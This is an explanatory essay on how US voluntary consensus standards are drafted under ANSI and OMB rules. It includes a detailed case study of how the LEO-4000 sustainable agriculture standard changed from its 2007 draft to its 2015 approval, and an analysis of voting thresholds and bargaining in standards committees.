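# How voluntary consensus standards change during drafting, and whether frontier AI safety standards would change the same way

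## What is a voluntary consensus standard, and what rules govern its drafting?

A voluntary consensus standard is a published set of criteria that a committee of interested parties writes under rules on openness, balance and objections. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. Such standards cover, for example, the dimensions of valve fittings and the ISO numbers on film. The organisation that runs the committee and publishes the standard is called the standards developer. It may be a professional society, a trade association or a membership body whose main work is developing standards. *Standards, Conformity Assessment, and Trade* (National Research Council, 1995) reprints a 1991 count of 41,500 private standards in force in the United States, alongside 52,000 federal ones, but it also cites an estimate that 25 to 30 percent of American standards were obsolete.

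Some voluntary consensus standards begin as demanding lists of required and forbidden practices and end up, years later, as criteria that measure results and leave the choice of technology open. Anyone who hopes to use standards to govern a new technology, such as frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), therefore has reason to ask how much of a first draft reaches publication. That depends partly on the drafting rules, which determine who sits on the committee, whose objections the standards developer has to answer, and which changes outsiders can see.

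### What sets it apart from other rules

A regulation binds by law. The National Research Council drew the line there, between voluntary standards and the mandatory ones that governments set, and then admitted that the line often blurs. Many state and local building codes require wiring to meet portions of the National Electrical Code, which a private non-profit body wrote. Large parts of the American boiler code, first written in 1914 because badly made boilers kept exploding, became compulsory in the same way. So "voluntary" describes a standard on the day its developer publishes it, and a legislature can change that afterwards by citing it. (In the European Union a harmonised standard, written at the Commission's request, gives firms that follow it a legal presumption of compliance once the Official Journal cites it.)

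A company policy is written by the company alone, which can change it at will. If the company's product dominates the market, its specifications may become a de facto standard, as IBM's personal computer architecture did in the 1980s, even though no committee of customers and competitors agreed to them.

Industry consortia are harder to classify. The Council counted them among the producers of voluntary consensus standards, but under American antitrust law their status depends on their procedures. The legal scholar Contreras (2019) describes a suit in which NSS Labs, a company that tested security products, accused the industry group AMTSO of antitrust violations. AMTSO replied that a 2004 statute protects standards developers from per se liability, meaning liability without an inquiry into a practice's actual effects. The statute covers only bodies whose procedures provide for openness,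 balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The Department of Justice intervened in June 2019 to argue that the court should not dismiss the claims yet, because whether AMTSO met these requirements was an open question of fact.

A code of practice convened by a government differs from a consensus standard in who decides on the text. The convening authority ordinarily picks the drafters, sets the deadline and accepts or rejects the text, whereas a standards committee votes on it. The two processes can look much alike from outside because firms and civil society groups may comment on each draft of a code.

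### The American system

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires U.S. federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. An agency is exempt if compliance would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical", provided its head explains why to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and rules. The requirement gives standards developers a strong motive to follow a recognised procedure, because agencies have no such duty to use other documents, such as a trade association's leaflet, in purchasing or regulation.

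Congress left "voluntary consensus standards body" undefined in that section. The definition agencies use comes from the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), which the White House still lists as the text in force. It has five elements:

- Openness: interested parties get meaningful opportunities to take part, without discrimination, under transparent procedures.
- Balance: a broad range of parties is meaningfully involved, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
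- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives adequate notice of meetings, allows time to review drafts, gives participants access to one another's views and objections, and has a fair way of resolving conflicts.
- Appeals: an impartial process exists for procedural complaints.
- Consensus: general agreement, "but not necessarily unanimity", after fair consideration of comments and objections.

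Agencies have considerable discretion over which standards they adopt. The Office of Management and Budget counts a standard as impractical if it would serve the agency's needs poorly, or if it would be more burdensome or less useful than another standard. The Office also tells agencies to consider how well a standard protects health, safety and the environment, so an agency need not adopt a weak standard even if its drafting followed every procedural rule.

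The detailed rules are in the Essential Requirements, the rulebook of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation that accredits developers and approves many of their documents as American National Standards. The current edition is dated January 2025 (ANSI, 2025), and ANSI gave accredited developers until 9 March 2026 to confirm that they comply with it (ANSI, 2026). Each developer also has its own procedures, which are subordinate to the rulebook. For example, the information technology laboratory of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has its own *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), which provide for a canvass, or poll of interested parties, and make the latest Essential Requirements the controlling document on every procedural question.

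### Balance and votes

To check balance, a developer assigns every committee member to an interest category, such as producer, user or general interest. ANSI asks developers to consider at least those three and to add others where appropriate, such as labour, insurance or regulatory agencies. It forbids creating categories to get round the balance rule. Customarily, no category holds more than one third of the seats on a committee that deals with safety, or a majority on any other committee. However, ANSI can approve a different formula, the prescribed remedy for an unbalanced committee is to seek more members, and nobody has to test whether one interest dominated unless an interested party alleges it in writing.

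ANSI's model voting rule, which developers may replace with an approved alternative, requires that a majority of the committee cast a ballot, counting abstentions, and that two thirds of those voting yes or no approve. Under the balance rule, producers can hold up to 10 seats on a safety committee of 30. If everyone votes yes or no, the other 20 members can pass a draft without them. But if five of those 20 do not vote, the remaining 15 make up only 60 percent of the votes, and the producers can block the draft. On a committee of 30 that does not deal with safety, producers can hold up to 15 seats, which is enough to block any draft but too few to pass one alone.

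Poor attendance has been a problem since the balance rule began. Yates and Murphy's *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting* traces the rule to the International Association for Testing Materials, formed in 1895. Its committee on iron and steel aimed to give half its seats to producers and half to consumers and unaffiliated engineers, but the American subcommittee had many more steelmakers than that. Critics called its rail specifications "too lenient" and a manufacturers' document. Its chairman, William Webster, answered in 1900 that he had added steelmakers to help get the specifications adopted, and that they came to meetings while the other engineers had been too busy to attend. Two years later the Americans broke away as the American Society for Testing Materials, which ruled that producers could never outnumber consumers and independent experts combined. The rule addressed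 the critics' complaint about the number of steelmakers, but not Webster's complaint that the people with the most at stake attend and the rest don't.

A member who loses the vote can also exit, which means quitting the committee or declining to adopt its standard, often in favour of a rival scheme. Because the standard is voluntary, none of these procedures can prevent exit.

### From proposal to publication

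A project to create or revise an American National Standard normally starts with a public notice in ANSI's bulletin, *Standards Action*. In a recent notice, a society of heating and refrigeration engineers proposed revising a method of testing automatic ice makers. The notice states why the society wants a revision (problems that appeared in testing), whom the work affects (manufacturers, testing organisations, a certification body and the Department of Energy) and which interest categories it will use. Anyone with a direct and material interest then has 30 days to comment. If a commenter claims that the project duplicates or conflicts with an existing standard, the developer must hold a meeting of the affected groups within 90 days to discuss whether there is a compelling need for the project. The outcome does not bind the developer unless it agrees to be bound. The project's scope can first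 change at this stage, and if certain particulars in the notice later change substantively, the developer must publish a revised notice.

The committee then writes its drafts, and outsiders see less of this stage than of any other. On request, the developer must tell interested parties each member's name, affiliation and interest category, and must name any sponsor who pays for an individual to take part. It must also announce meetings. But it has to seek public comment only on the proposal it chooses to list, and it may list that proposal "at any stage", even at the same time as the final ballot. Until then, the committee can keep its working drafts private. It could delete half of its first draft without having to explain the change to the public, although a member who objected would have a right to a hearing.

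Once the proposal is listed, changes to it can be traced. Comment periods vary in length. *Public Comment Period Open for Industry Safety Standards* (Woodshop News, 2026) announced a 45-day period for two woodworking machinery standards, from 24 July to 7 September 2026. If an interested party in a World Trade Organization member country requests it, the period must total at least 60 days, with exceptions for urgent matters of safety, health or the environment. The developer must try to resolve every objection that comes with relevant comments, and must tell each objector in writing what it decided and why. If an objection remains unresolved, the developer must also tell the objector that an appeals process exists. Any substantive change to the text goes out for public comment again, and goes to the committee with the unresolved objections so that members can change their votes.

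The developer must answer objectors but need not agree with them. ANSI also lets it treat a comment unrelated to the proposal under consideration as a new proposal, to be considered later. An objection that a revision leaves out the most important hazard may therefore be deferred to a project nobody has started. The developer sends its written reasons to the objector, and sends the file of unresolved objections to the committee and, in most cases, to ANSI's Board of Standards Review. It has no general duty to publish either the reasons or the file.

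Appeals come next. A developer only has to hear procedural appeals, which are complaints about how it acted or failed to act, including complaints that a technical issue never got due process. It may choose to hear appeals on substance as well. The appellant must show harm. An environmental group that thinks a limit is too lax can argue that the committee ignored its evidence, but it has no right to have an appeals panel tighten the limit. The developer must finish its own appeals before it submits its evidence of consensus to ANSI, and a party can then appeal ANSI's approval.

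A published standard is not necessarily free to read, because developers hold the copyright and many sell their standards. When an agency writes a standard into a regulation, the Office of Management and Budget suggests it consider whether the developer will let people read the text online for free during the comment period. After publication, the standard comes up for review, ordinarily within five years, and the committee can revise, reaffirm or withdraw it. Some developers keep a standard continuously open to amendment, so a revision needs no new project notice. The Office of Management and Budget accepts that an agency may keep citing an older edition if the new one's benefits don't justify its costs, so the law can differ from the current standard.

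### Three ways of writing one requirement

Nothing so far determines what kind of demand a committee writes down. Take a hard hat, and the aim of protecting a worker from a falling brick. (The wording and figures that follow are invented.)

A design criterion specifies the method, material or technology to use or avoid: "The shell shall be polyethylene at least 2 mm thick." A performance criterion specifies a result and how to measure it, but lets the manufacturer choose how to achieve it: "When a 3.5 kg weight falls 1.5 m onto the crown, the helmet shall transmit no more than 4,000 newtons to the head." A process criterion requires the manufacturer to have and follow a procedure, but doesn't specify what the procedure must achieve: "The manufacturer shall assess impact hazards, keep a written test plan and investigate every reported failure."

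An inspector checks a design requirement with a gauge and a performance requirement with a test rig. For a management system requirement, the inspector reads files, and a firm with excellent files can still sell a bad helmet. Congress included all three types when it defined technical standards as "performance-based or design-specific technical specifications and related management systems practices", and official policy is to prefer performance criteria where they are feasible. Most standards combine the types. *ANSI is Seeking Public Review of Head Protection Standard Revision*, from the safety equipment trade association ISEA, describes a proposed revision of the American hard-hat standard that keeps the core performance requirements unchanged and adds optional requirements. Some of these concern results, such as the force that reaches the head from an off-centre blow, and another concerns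 a specific piece of equipment, the chinstrap.

A criterion is technology-neutral if it neither requires nor excludes any particular technology. The polyethylene rule is not neutral. The falling-weight rule is neutral as written, but if only one material could meet its limit, it would still exclude the others. Neutrality is separate from stringency, which is how much a standard requires beyond what firms already do. A limit of 4,000 newtons is stringent if most helmets on sale transmit 6,000, but it requires no change if they all transmit 2,000. The drafting rules leave stringency to the committee. When commenters asked the Office of Management and Budget about "leadership standards", which deliberately exceed minimum thresholds, it replied that it does not regard them as different from any others.

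### Scope drift

Scope drift is a change, during drafting, in what a standard covers or demands compared with its first draft or stated purpose. Drift may narrow, widen, weaken or strengthen the standard, and the term does not imply that the change is good or bad. Circular A-119 is a government policy, not a consensus standard, but its revision shows why comparing drafts is not enough to judge a change. In its 2014 proposal, the Office of Management and Budget wanted standards bodies to offer meaningful opportunities to participate "at all stages" and to give participants "full access" to one another's views and objections. Many commenters called the first demand a burden, and several said that the rules on transparency and due process already covered it. Others thought the second impractical. The final 2016 text dropped "at all stages" and changed "full access" to "access". Commenters also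 complained that the proposed definition of balance missed its main purpose, and the office responded by adding that no single interest should dominate decision-making. One round of comments therefore led to weaker wording on openness and stronger wording on balance. Whether the deletions reduced openness in practice depends on whether the deleted words would have opened any meeting or file that the remaining duties leave closed, and answering that requires evidence about how committees behave.

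## How did the US sustainable agriculture standard change between 2007 and 2015?

LEO-4000, the American National Standard for Sustainable Agriculture, took more than eight years to write. A certification company published the first draft in April 2007, and ANSI approved the finished standard in November 2015. In between, the committee set aside the first draft, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) asked ANSI to revoke the developer's accreditation, and 13 members who represented conventional farming resigned.

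*Legitimacy and Standard Development in Multi-stakeholder Initiatives*, by Hatanaka and Konefal, gives the fullest account of what happened inside the committee. The two sociologists interviewed 17 people in 2011 and 2012: 11 sitting members, three former members, two observers and a facilitator who worked for the developer. They also attended meetings from 2011 onwards and read minutes, letters and press coverage. They have less evidence from the side that left, because the interviews came after the first wave of resignations and included only three former members. One interviewee worked for an organisation that had left, but was not the person who had resigned. The sociologists did not attend the June 2010 meeting at which the committee split, so their account of it relies on documents and on what people remembered a year or two later.

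### The first draft

Scientific Certification Systems (SCS), a Californian company that certifies environmental and food claims, published SCS-001, a draft "practice standard" for crop producers, handlers and processors, on 13 April 2007. Greenhouse Management's *Johna Roth talks about a national sustainable agricultural standard*, an interview from early in the process, lists the draft's eight elements: crop production, energy and resources, ecosystems, waste, labour, community benefits, product quality, and product safety. A core text applied to every crop, and annexes for particular sectors could follow later. Many of the minimum practices simply referred to existing government regulations.

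Other parts of SCS-001 went further, with a phase-out of dangerous agrochemicals, a path for moving to organic practices, and targets for energy efficiency, greenhouse gas emissions and soil carbon storage (Leonardo Academy, 2007). It applied to distributors, brokers and retailers as well as growers, and SCS was already using it to certify cut flowers and potted plants. The draft mixed design criteria, such as the agrochemical phase-out, with performance criteria, such as the emissions targets, from the start. Hatanaka and Konefal call it largely "beyond organic" because it pointed farms towards organic methods and added social and economic demands that the US organic standard lacks.

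SCS asked the Leonardo Academy, a small non-profit in Madison, Wisconsin, to turn the draft into an American National Standard. The academy, which ANSI had accredited as a standards developer, took charge in September 2007. It used a route that ANSI then offered for a "draft standard for trial use", which begins with a written text rather than only a notice of a project. This probably seemed sensible because SCS had already done the work, but it gave opponents a document to attack before there was a committee to defend or amend it.

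### Pressure from outside the committee

Early in 2008, the Biotechnology Industry Association and others wrote to Michael Arny, the academy's president. They complained that the draft excluded particular technologies and management practices from the outset, and that the academy had not properly notified everyone whom the standard would affect. Arny replied in February that SCS-001 was a "placeholder document" and that the committee could modify all of it.

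In May and June, the Deputy Secretary of Agriculture, Charles Conner, sent two letters objecting that the draft's definition of sustainable agriculture left out modern biotechnology and synthetic fertilisers. He argued that both fell well within the definition in federal law.

In response to the complaint about notice, the academy announced SCS-001 a second time in ANSI's bulletin, which gave affected parties another chance to challenge the draft's registration. It also extended the deadline for joining the committee to July. When it did so, it had 1,400 interested parties on its contact list but only 70 applications, according to Leonardo Academy's *National Sustainable Agriculture Standard Will Revolutionize American Agricultural Production and Markets* (2008). By the end of July it had 175 applications (Leonardo Academy 2008), though it later put the number at "nearly 200," a figure Hatanaka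 and Konefal repeat. The academy enlarged the committee from 40 seats to 58 to include more sectors. SCS applied like everyone else and got one seat.

The government was still dissatisfied, and on 11 and 12 September 2008 senior officials at USDA and the Department of Commerce wrote to ANSI asking it to revoke the academy's accreditation. ANSI heard both sides on 19 December and rejected USDA's claim on 13 January 2009, but warned the academy to make sure the committee sufficiently represented all stakeholders.

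Hatanaka, Konefal and Constance (2012), in *A tripartite standards regime analysis of the contested development*, argue that agribusiness and USDA used procedural complaints to influence the standard's content, and they refer to a "captured state". The letters support the claim about influence, since Conner objected to what the draft excluded and only the remedy he sought was procedural. Capture is harder to establish. USDA did repeat what the biotechnology industry had said a few months earlier, but the draft seemed to conflict with USDA's own statutory definition, so the department had a reason to object whether or not the industry asked it to.

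### What the committee decided before the split

The committee first met on 25 and 26 September 2008, two weeks after the letters to ANSI, and spent most of the meeting discussing whether to keep SCS-001. It voted, with two objections, to set the draft aside and treat it as one reference document among several. More than 50 representatives attended, so nearly all the environmental and organic members must have supported the motion or let it pass. SCS didn't resist either. In August, SCS Global Services' *First Ever National Initiative to Establish Sustainable Agriculture Standard (SCS-001)* (2008) had already stated that subcommittees would negotiate the final standard's contents.

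Not everyone in alternative farming thought the initiative was worth defending. Scott Pittman, who directed the Permaculture Institute, called it "total Greenwash with no substance" in *Sust Ag standard moves into highgear* (Pittman, 2008), a mailing-list reply to the academy's announcement of the vote. He complained that nobody had defined sustainability. He had a point, because the members themselves disagreed on what sustainability meant, on whether a standard was needed at all, and on whether they were writing for most American farms or for a niche.

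In May 2009 the committee adopted three recommendations from the leaders of its task forces:

- The standard should end at the farm gate.
- It should initially cover only crops.
- It should be performance based.

The decision to stop at the farm gate narrowed the standard, because SCS-001 had extended to retailers. The restriction to crops kept the existing scope, since SCS-001 was also a standard for crops. Some members had wanted to add livestock, but the committee declined. The decision on performance changed the type of criterion, at least in principle. It suited conventional members, who wanted quantitative measures and a standard open to every technology, but appealed less to those who wanted to rule out genetically modified (GM) crops. Even so, Hatanaka and Konefal report no fight over it.

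One reason may be that the decision settled less than it seemed to. At the same meeting, members listed what they called "elephant issues", which included the acceptability of agrochemicals, fertiliser and biotechnology, and the minimum thresholds for a sustainability score. A committee can agree to measure results and still disagree about whether a field of GM maize with good results should count as sustainable.

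The project was also short of money. Leonardo Academy (2009) appealed for $400,000 to $500,000 a year and said that several members could not attend the May meeting without help with travel. In the same announcement, SCS promised to transfer the copyright in any finished standard to a charity, which removed one reason to suspect that SCS, a certifier, was writing a standard to sell.

### The votes of June 2010

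By the time the committee met in Fayetteville, Arkansas, on 14 and 15 June 2010, its members had formed two camps, though some belonged to neither. The American Farm Bureau Federation, the National Corn Growers Association and the American Soybean Association led the conventional camp. Environmental groups, certifiers and academics formed the other and called themselves the Earthworms. They ran their own mailing list and coordinated votes by laptop during meetings. A former member told Hatanaka and Konefal that the conventional side then had no choice but to work together as well.

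The main formal question was whether the standard should have several levels of achievement or a single pass mark, but the underlying dispute was over GM crops. One member of the Earthworms recalled that the group had come to keep GM crops out of the basic definition of sustainable agriculture.

The committee approved three sets of guiding principles, one each for economic, social and environmental criteria. Garden Center Magazine's *Sustainable Agriculture Standards Committee holds 3rd meeting* lists their subjects, which include labour rights, biodiversity, soil health, farm inputs and greenhouse gases. All three votes were close, and the Earthworms tended to win. Hatanaka and Konefal give no tallies. One interviewee mentioned a vote of 27 to 25, but probably as an illustration, because 3BL Media's *Sustainable Agriculture Standards Committee Reports Progress Toward Developing an American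 National Standard* says that only 50 members took part. Because the votes were close, attendance mattered. Two organic food companies, Organic Valley and Stonyfield, had given money to help underfunded participants attend, but who received it and how they voted are unknown.

### Two accounts of the resignations

On 18 October 2010 ten members resigned in a joint letter, which 46 other agricultural organisations endorsed. (Greenhouse Grower's *Leonardo Academy Responds To Ag Withdrawal* reported that the academy counted 11 resignations, and the difference is unexplained.) Three more members left on 9 February 2011.

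Those who resigned blamed the committee's make-up. In AgriBusiness Global's *Production Agriculture Withdraws From Sustainability Standards*, Russell Williams of the Farm Bureau said that environmental groups, certification consultants and organic farming proponents dominated the committee and had no desire to speak for the 95 percent of farmers a standard would affect. Ron Moore of the American Soybean Association added that farmers would accept a standard only if they were fairly represented in writing it. One member who had left told Hatanaka and Konefal that the Earthworms had acted in bad faith in Fayetteville by letting everyone believe in a consensus, then changing position at the last second because they had the votes. Another complained that the academy talked about consensus while a motion needed only a bare majority. The three who resigned in February also expected other initiatives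 to produce meaningful standards faster.

The people who stayed, by contrast, thought the committee had been well balanced until the conventional members walked out, and pointed out that the resignations followed narrow defeats. Several said that the departing members had gone silent for four months after Fayetteville, that even Arny could not reach them, and that they had then resigned by press release. To many who stayed, including some who considered themselves neutral, this looked like a political move to discredit the whole initiative.

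The list of officers is hard to reconcile with the claim that conventional farming had only a minor voice. Moore was elected vice-chair, with an employee of the horticultural company Ball as secretary (CSRwire, 2008), and he was acting chair on the day he resigned. However, a chair has one vote like everybody else, and Moore's side had been losing.

The members had never agreed on how to count the balance of seats. At the first meeting, a horticulture professor from Wisconsin said that animal agriculture was missing, and Jonathan Kaplan of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, replied that environmentalists held fewer than one seat in four and producers probably more than half. ANSI's balance rule could not settle this, because its producer category included both conventional and alternative farmers, such as soybean growers and organic vegetable growers. Hatanaka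 and Konefal report that the academy tried to balance these two sides as well, but equal numbers would still have seemed unfair to people who saw themselves as speaking for 95 percent of farmers.

Losing votes explains the timing of the resignations better than the allocation of seats does, because the allocation had been much the same for two years. Several interviewees on the alternative side admitted that they would probably have resigned too if the votes had gone the other way. It is less clear why the conventional members left so early. Under ANSI's model two-thirds rule, a camp that narrowly lost majority votes could still expect to block the final text. But the academy may have used a different threshold for that ballot, and the 13 who left held less than a quarter of the 58 seats, so they would have needed their allies to stay and vote.

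### From the resignations to ANSI's approval

Work in the subcommittees largely stopped. The next full meeting slipped from January to April 2011, when the committee raised the threshold for passing a motion from 50 to 60 percent of the members present. Seven new members had joined by then, but the committee had only 48 members in early 2012. Interviewees from both camps agreed that it had become less balanced and now leaned towards alternative agriculture. Industry was still represented. Leonardo Academy's *National Sustainable Agriculture Standard Working Group Prepares Draft Standard for Committee Review* (2012) names the chair as Brian McElroy, who worked for the berry company Driscoll's.

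A working group finished a narrative draft in March 2012. The following year, Leonardo Academy planned a pilot to document how farms with USDA organic certification would have "a tremendous leg up" towards meeting the new standard, Perishable News reported. The academy opened the draft to public comment in December 2013, and the committee voted on it during the same period. In Leonardo Academy's *National Sustainable Agriculture Standard (LEO-4000) Public Comment Period Launched* (2013), Arny described a "four-tiered standard" for producers at every stage on the way to sustainability, so the committee had chosen levels over a single pass mark. The committee then made what Arny called "significant upgrades" and asked for a second round of comments, according to Leonardo Academy's *National Sustainable Agriculture Standard (LEO-4000) Moves Closer*. ANSI approved the standard three years after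 the October 2012 completion date that members had set in Fayetteville.

### SCS-001 and LEO-4000 compared

The academy sells the text of LEO-4000 and does not post it for free. The fullest public descriptions are Leonardo Academy's *ANSI Approves LEO-4000* (2015) and Green Building Law Update's *Sustainable Agriculture Standard Announced* (2016). Neither mentions a rule on GM crops or synthetic fertiliser, the two issues on which USDA had attacked SCS-001.

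| Matter | SCS-001 (2007) | LEO-4000 (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Crops, from grower to retailer | Crops; growers seek certification, and processors and retailers can register as users |
| GM crops | Excluded, in USDA's reading | No rule in the public descriptions |
| Synthetic pesticides | Phase-out of dangerous agrochemicals; path to organic practices | Agrochemicals are a topic; no rule in the public descriptions |
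| Synthetic fertiliser | Excluded, in USDA's reading | No rule in the public descriptions |
| Labour | Fair labour practices | Wages and benefits, work agreements, child labour, health and safety, housing |
| Structure | Minimum practices and targets; core text with sector annexes | Bronze, silver, gold and platinum levels; prerequisites, general indicators and optional indicators |

The standard still covered labour after eight years, and the public descriptions list those provisions in some detail. The most visible change was in how a farm qualifies. Under LEO-4000, a farm must meet all the prerequisites, 80 percent of the general indicators and 20 percent of the optional ones, according to Green Building Law Update. It can therefore fail a fifth of the general indicators and still qualify, so which category a requirement is in matters as much as its wording. If the committee had kept a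 ban on GM seed as a prerequisite, for example, it would have shut out most American maize and soybean farms. If the ban had been one general indicator among many, those farms would have lost a point or two.

The approved standard also measures results less consistently than the May 2009 decision implied. Green Building Law Update describes performance-based metrics as a goal of LEO-4000, and gives the example of a limit on water use per acre instead of a list of approved irrigation equipment. But every farm must also write a Producer Sustainability Plan, which is a process criterion. The academy also wrote of "optional actions" that a farm chooses and implements, a term that refers to what a farmer does, regardless of the results.

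SCS-001 may have been less absolute than its opponents made it sound. It called for phasing out agrochemicals over time, and only "dangerous" ones, and its path to organic practices assumed farms that were not yet organic. Both standards mix practices and scores, but SCS-001 relied more on practices and the later standard relies more on scores.

### Did industry members dilute the draft?

The committee dropped SCS-001 at its first meeting with almost no dissent. It chose performance criteria 17 months before the October 2010 resignations, but that choice didn't persuade the conventional members to stay. They mostly lost when the committee voted on the principles in Fayetteville. They then left, and the committee wrote most of the standard's text without them. This order of events suggests that the standard didn't change because industry members joined the committee and weakened a strict draft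 until they could accept it.

Industry and government did get rid of the first draft, SCS-001, but from outside the committee, by sending letters to the academy and threatening its accreditation. Seven months before any committee member could vote on the draft, Arny had conceded that everything in it was open to change. ANSI ruled in the academy's favour in January 2009, too late to save the draft.

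The levels and the percentage scores are harder to attribute to either camp. Hatanaka and Konefal don't report which camp wanted a standard with levels, and the committee was still discussing the idea in June 2010. The version that ANSI approved came from a committee that leaned towards alternative agriculture, so if the scoring made LEO-4000 easier to meet, the remaining members chose to make it so. They had a reason to, because a standard with a single demanding level would have attracted few farms beyond the organic ones. Leonardo Academy's *Pilot Program Announced for American National Standard for Sustainable Agriculture* advertised the four levels as an "on ramp" for new users. The members who had left may still have had some influence, since the academy had told them that they were welcome to return and conventional farms made up most of the market it hoped to reach, but the documents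 neither confirm nor exclude this. The levels alone don't prove that the standard got weaker, because the top level may be very demanding even if the bottom one is easy.

### Uptake and the rival schemes

In April 2016, Leonardo Academy's *The American National Standard for Sustainable Agriculture (ANSI/LEO-4000) Is Open to Registrants!* (2016) invited growers to register. For the first year they could certify themselves at bronze level. Beyond that they needed a verifier licensed by the academy, which Green Building Law Update considered a drawback. ANSI then launched a pilot programme to accredit certification bodies for LEO-4000. In March 2017 it extended the deadline for certifiers to apply from 10 March to 10 May. ANSI gave no reason, but the extension suggests that it was short of applicants.

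There is little evidence of what happened after that. The announcements contain no count of certified farms. In April 2026, the newest items in a list of the Leonardo Academy's press releases were from March and May 2017. This is weak evidence of inactivity, since an organisation can keep working without issuing press releases. LEO-4000 looks dormant, but it is unclear whether anyone carried out its five-year review, which would ordinarily have been due by late 2020, or whether the standard formally remains in force.

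Other schemes were competing for the same farms. The conventional members had said in 2010 that they would pursue sustainability "in another venue", and at least three national initiatives already existed: Field to Market, which the Keystone Center ran, the Stewardship Index for Specialty Crops, and the Sustainability Consortium. *Multi-stakeholder initiatives and the divergent construction and implementation of sustainable agriculture* (Konefal, Hatanaka and Constance, 2017) compared LEO-4000 with the first two. Field to Market published indicators for measuring outcomes on farms and an online "Fieldprint" calculator, and the Stewardship Index published a set of working metrics. A metric is less demanding than a standard because a farmer can calculate water or energy use without having to reach a particular value.

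Konefal and colleagues found two visions of sustainability among the three initiatives. One is efficiency, meaning fewer resources and less damage for each unit produced, and the other is keeping farms and ecosystems resilient. They trace the divergence to how the initiatives were governed, and conclude that such bodies tend to reproduce the existing balance of power among their members. They expect these bodies to make incremental improvements and think that deeper change may need other forms of governance.

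SCS, which had started the national process, also ran a separate certification scheme. The company, now called SCS Global Services, later published a second version of its Sustainably Grown standard for comment.

### Balance, fair procedure and adoption

Hatanaka and Konefal explain these events using three things that are supposed to make a private standard legitimate: a balanced committee (input legitimacy), fair and open decisions (procedural legitimacy), and support and adoption by the people concerned (output legitimacy). They argue that these conflicted in this case, although researchers usually assume that they reinforce one another. The academy recruited so wide a range of members that the committee could not agree. After the conventional members left, the committee cooperated better but was no longer balanced, and it had lost the organisations best placed to persuade ordinary farms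 to adopt the standard. Conventional interviewees predicted that LEO-4000 would be a "niche" standard or "irrelevant". Hatanaka and Konefal finished their article in October 2012, three years before ANSI approved the standard, and the thin record since then fits the prediction.

The voting rule may share the blame with diversity. The committee decided its most divisive questions by bare majority, so a camp with slightly more than half the votes could win everything and had little reason to compromise. Members seem to have noticed this, since they raised the threshold at the first meeting after the resignations. A higher threshold in Fayetteville might have produced weaker principles, or none, but it would have removed the complaint that the academy was calling a majority a consensus.

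One interviewee said the standard would have had to be weaker to include the big field crops, so the committee was choosing between weak rules on many acres and strong rules on few. The interviewee did not know which was better for the environment. For example, a hypothetical standard that cuts pesticide use by 5 percent on 100 million acres would reduce total use as much as one that cuts it by 50 percent on 10 million, if the farms start from the same level per acre. LEO-4000 seems to have ended up covering few acres, and its published descriptions don't show whether its rules are strong.

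*Legitimation and De-legitimation in Non-State Governance* (Hatanaka and Konefal, 2017), a later chapter based on 34 interviews, concludes more broadly that private bodies that rely on democratic principles for their legitimacy are limited in how stringent their standards can be. LEO-4000 makes this plausible, because its committee wrote a standard with an easy entry level even after the conventional camp had left. But a certifier working alone might have made the same choice, since it also needs farms to sign up. SCS's Sustainably Grown standard would be the obvious comparison, because it shares an origin with LEO-4000 but developed outside the academy's committee.

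## Why do standards change while a committee drafts them?

A committee may change a draft because the draft was poor, because some members can block it or threaten to leave, or because firms can turn to a friendlier standards body. Drafts may also change because only some members can afford to attend for years, because one side holds most of the technical facts, or because a government puts pressure on the developer. Several of these causes affected LEO-4000 at the same time, so that case can't show how much each one matters. Larger samples of standards and some simple arithmetic help separate them.

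### Ordinary correction

Many changes to a draft have little to do with anyone's commercial interest. Balzarova and Castka (2012), in *Stakeholders’ Influence and Contribution to Social Standards Development*, studied ISO 26000, a guidance standard on social responsibility from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They coded all 2,052 comments on one working draft, then read the next draft to see which comments had changed it. About 53 percent of the comments tried to improve the text, for example by clarifying wording or removing repetition, and another 9 percent asked for links to other documents. Another 21 percent tried to prevent consequences that the commenter thought harmful, and 14 percent promoted a position on the standard's design, such as how strict or flexible it should be. These percentages count every comment equally, however large the change it proposed,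 so the smaller groups of comments may have mattered more than the editing.

A second estimate comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules. It publishes some documents as standards and others, without endorsement, as information or experiments. Both kinds go through the same process, but *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) reports that the standards went through an average of 7.6 revisions and the unendorsed documents 5.7. Firms have little reason to fight over a document nobody has to comply with, so about three quarters of the revisions to a typical standard would probably have happened without any commercial conflict. The share may be higher if standards are also harder to write.

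### What a blocking minority can do

Suppose a committee has 58 members, as LEO-4000's did at first, and two thirds must approve a draft. If all of them vote, the draft needs 39 yes votes, so it takes at least 20 no votes to block it.

Members differ in the most stringent draft they would accept. Under a simple majority, the supporters of a strict standard need the 30 most willing members. Under the two-thirds rule they need 39, so they have to soften the draft until the 39th most willing member accepts it. ANSI's customary one-third limit for safety committees would give producers at most 19 seats on this committee, so they would need at least one ally to block a draft.

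A minority that wants a stricter standard can also block a draft. Twenty environmentalists could vote down a weak one, but they would then have no standard at all, and they joined to change what firms do. A firm that is content with current practice loses little from a deadlock. A high voting threshold therefore tends to help whichever side can do without the standard. In safety work that will often be industry, though not if firms need a standard to sell abroad or to avoid legislation.

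### Delay as a bargaining tool

A minority that can't defeat a draft can still delay it. Simcoe models this as a repeated bargain. Each committee member sponsors its own technology, and only one can become the standard. In every round, the members spend resources to take part, and each may come up with a better design. The member with the best design then makes the others an offer, which may include concessions such as a technical compromise or a promise to license patents on generous terms. If anyone refuses, the committee goes on to another round.

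Two quantities determine whether the committee takes too long. The first, ω, is a member's private gain if its own technology wins. The second, γ, is the fraction of what one member gives up in a concession that the recipient gains. If ω is zero, members don't care whose design wins, and they stop as soon as further searching isn't worthwhile. If γ is 1, the winner can fully compensate the losers, and the committee again stops at the right time. When members gain privately from winning and part of each concession is wasted, the losers hold out for too long.

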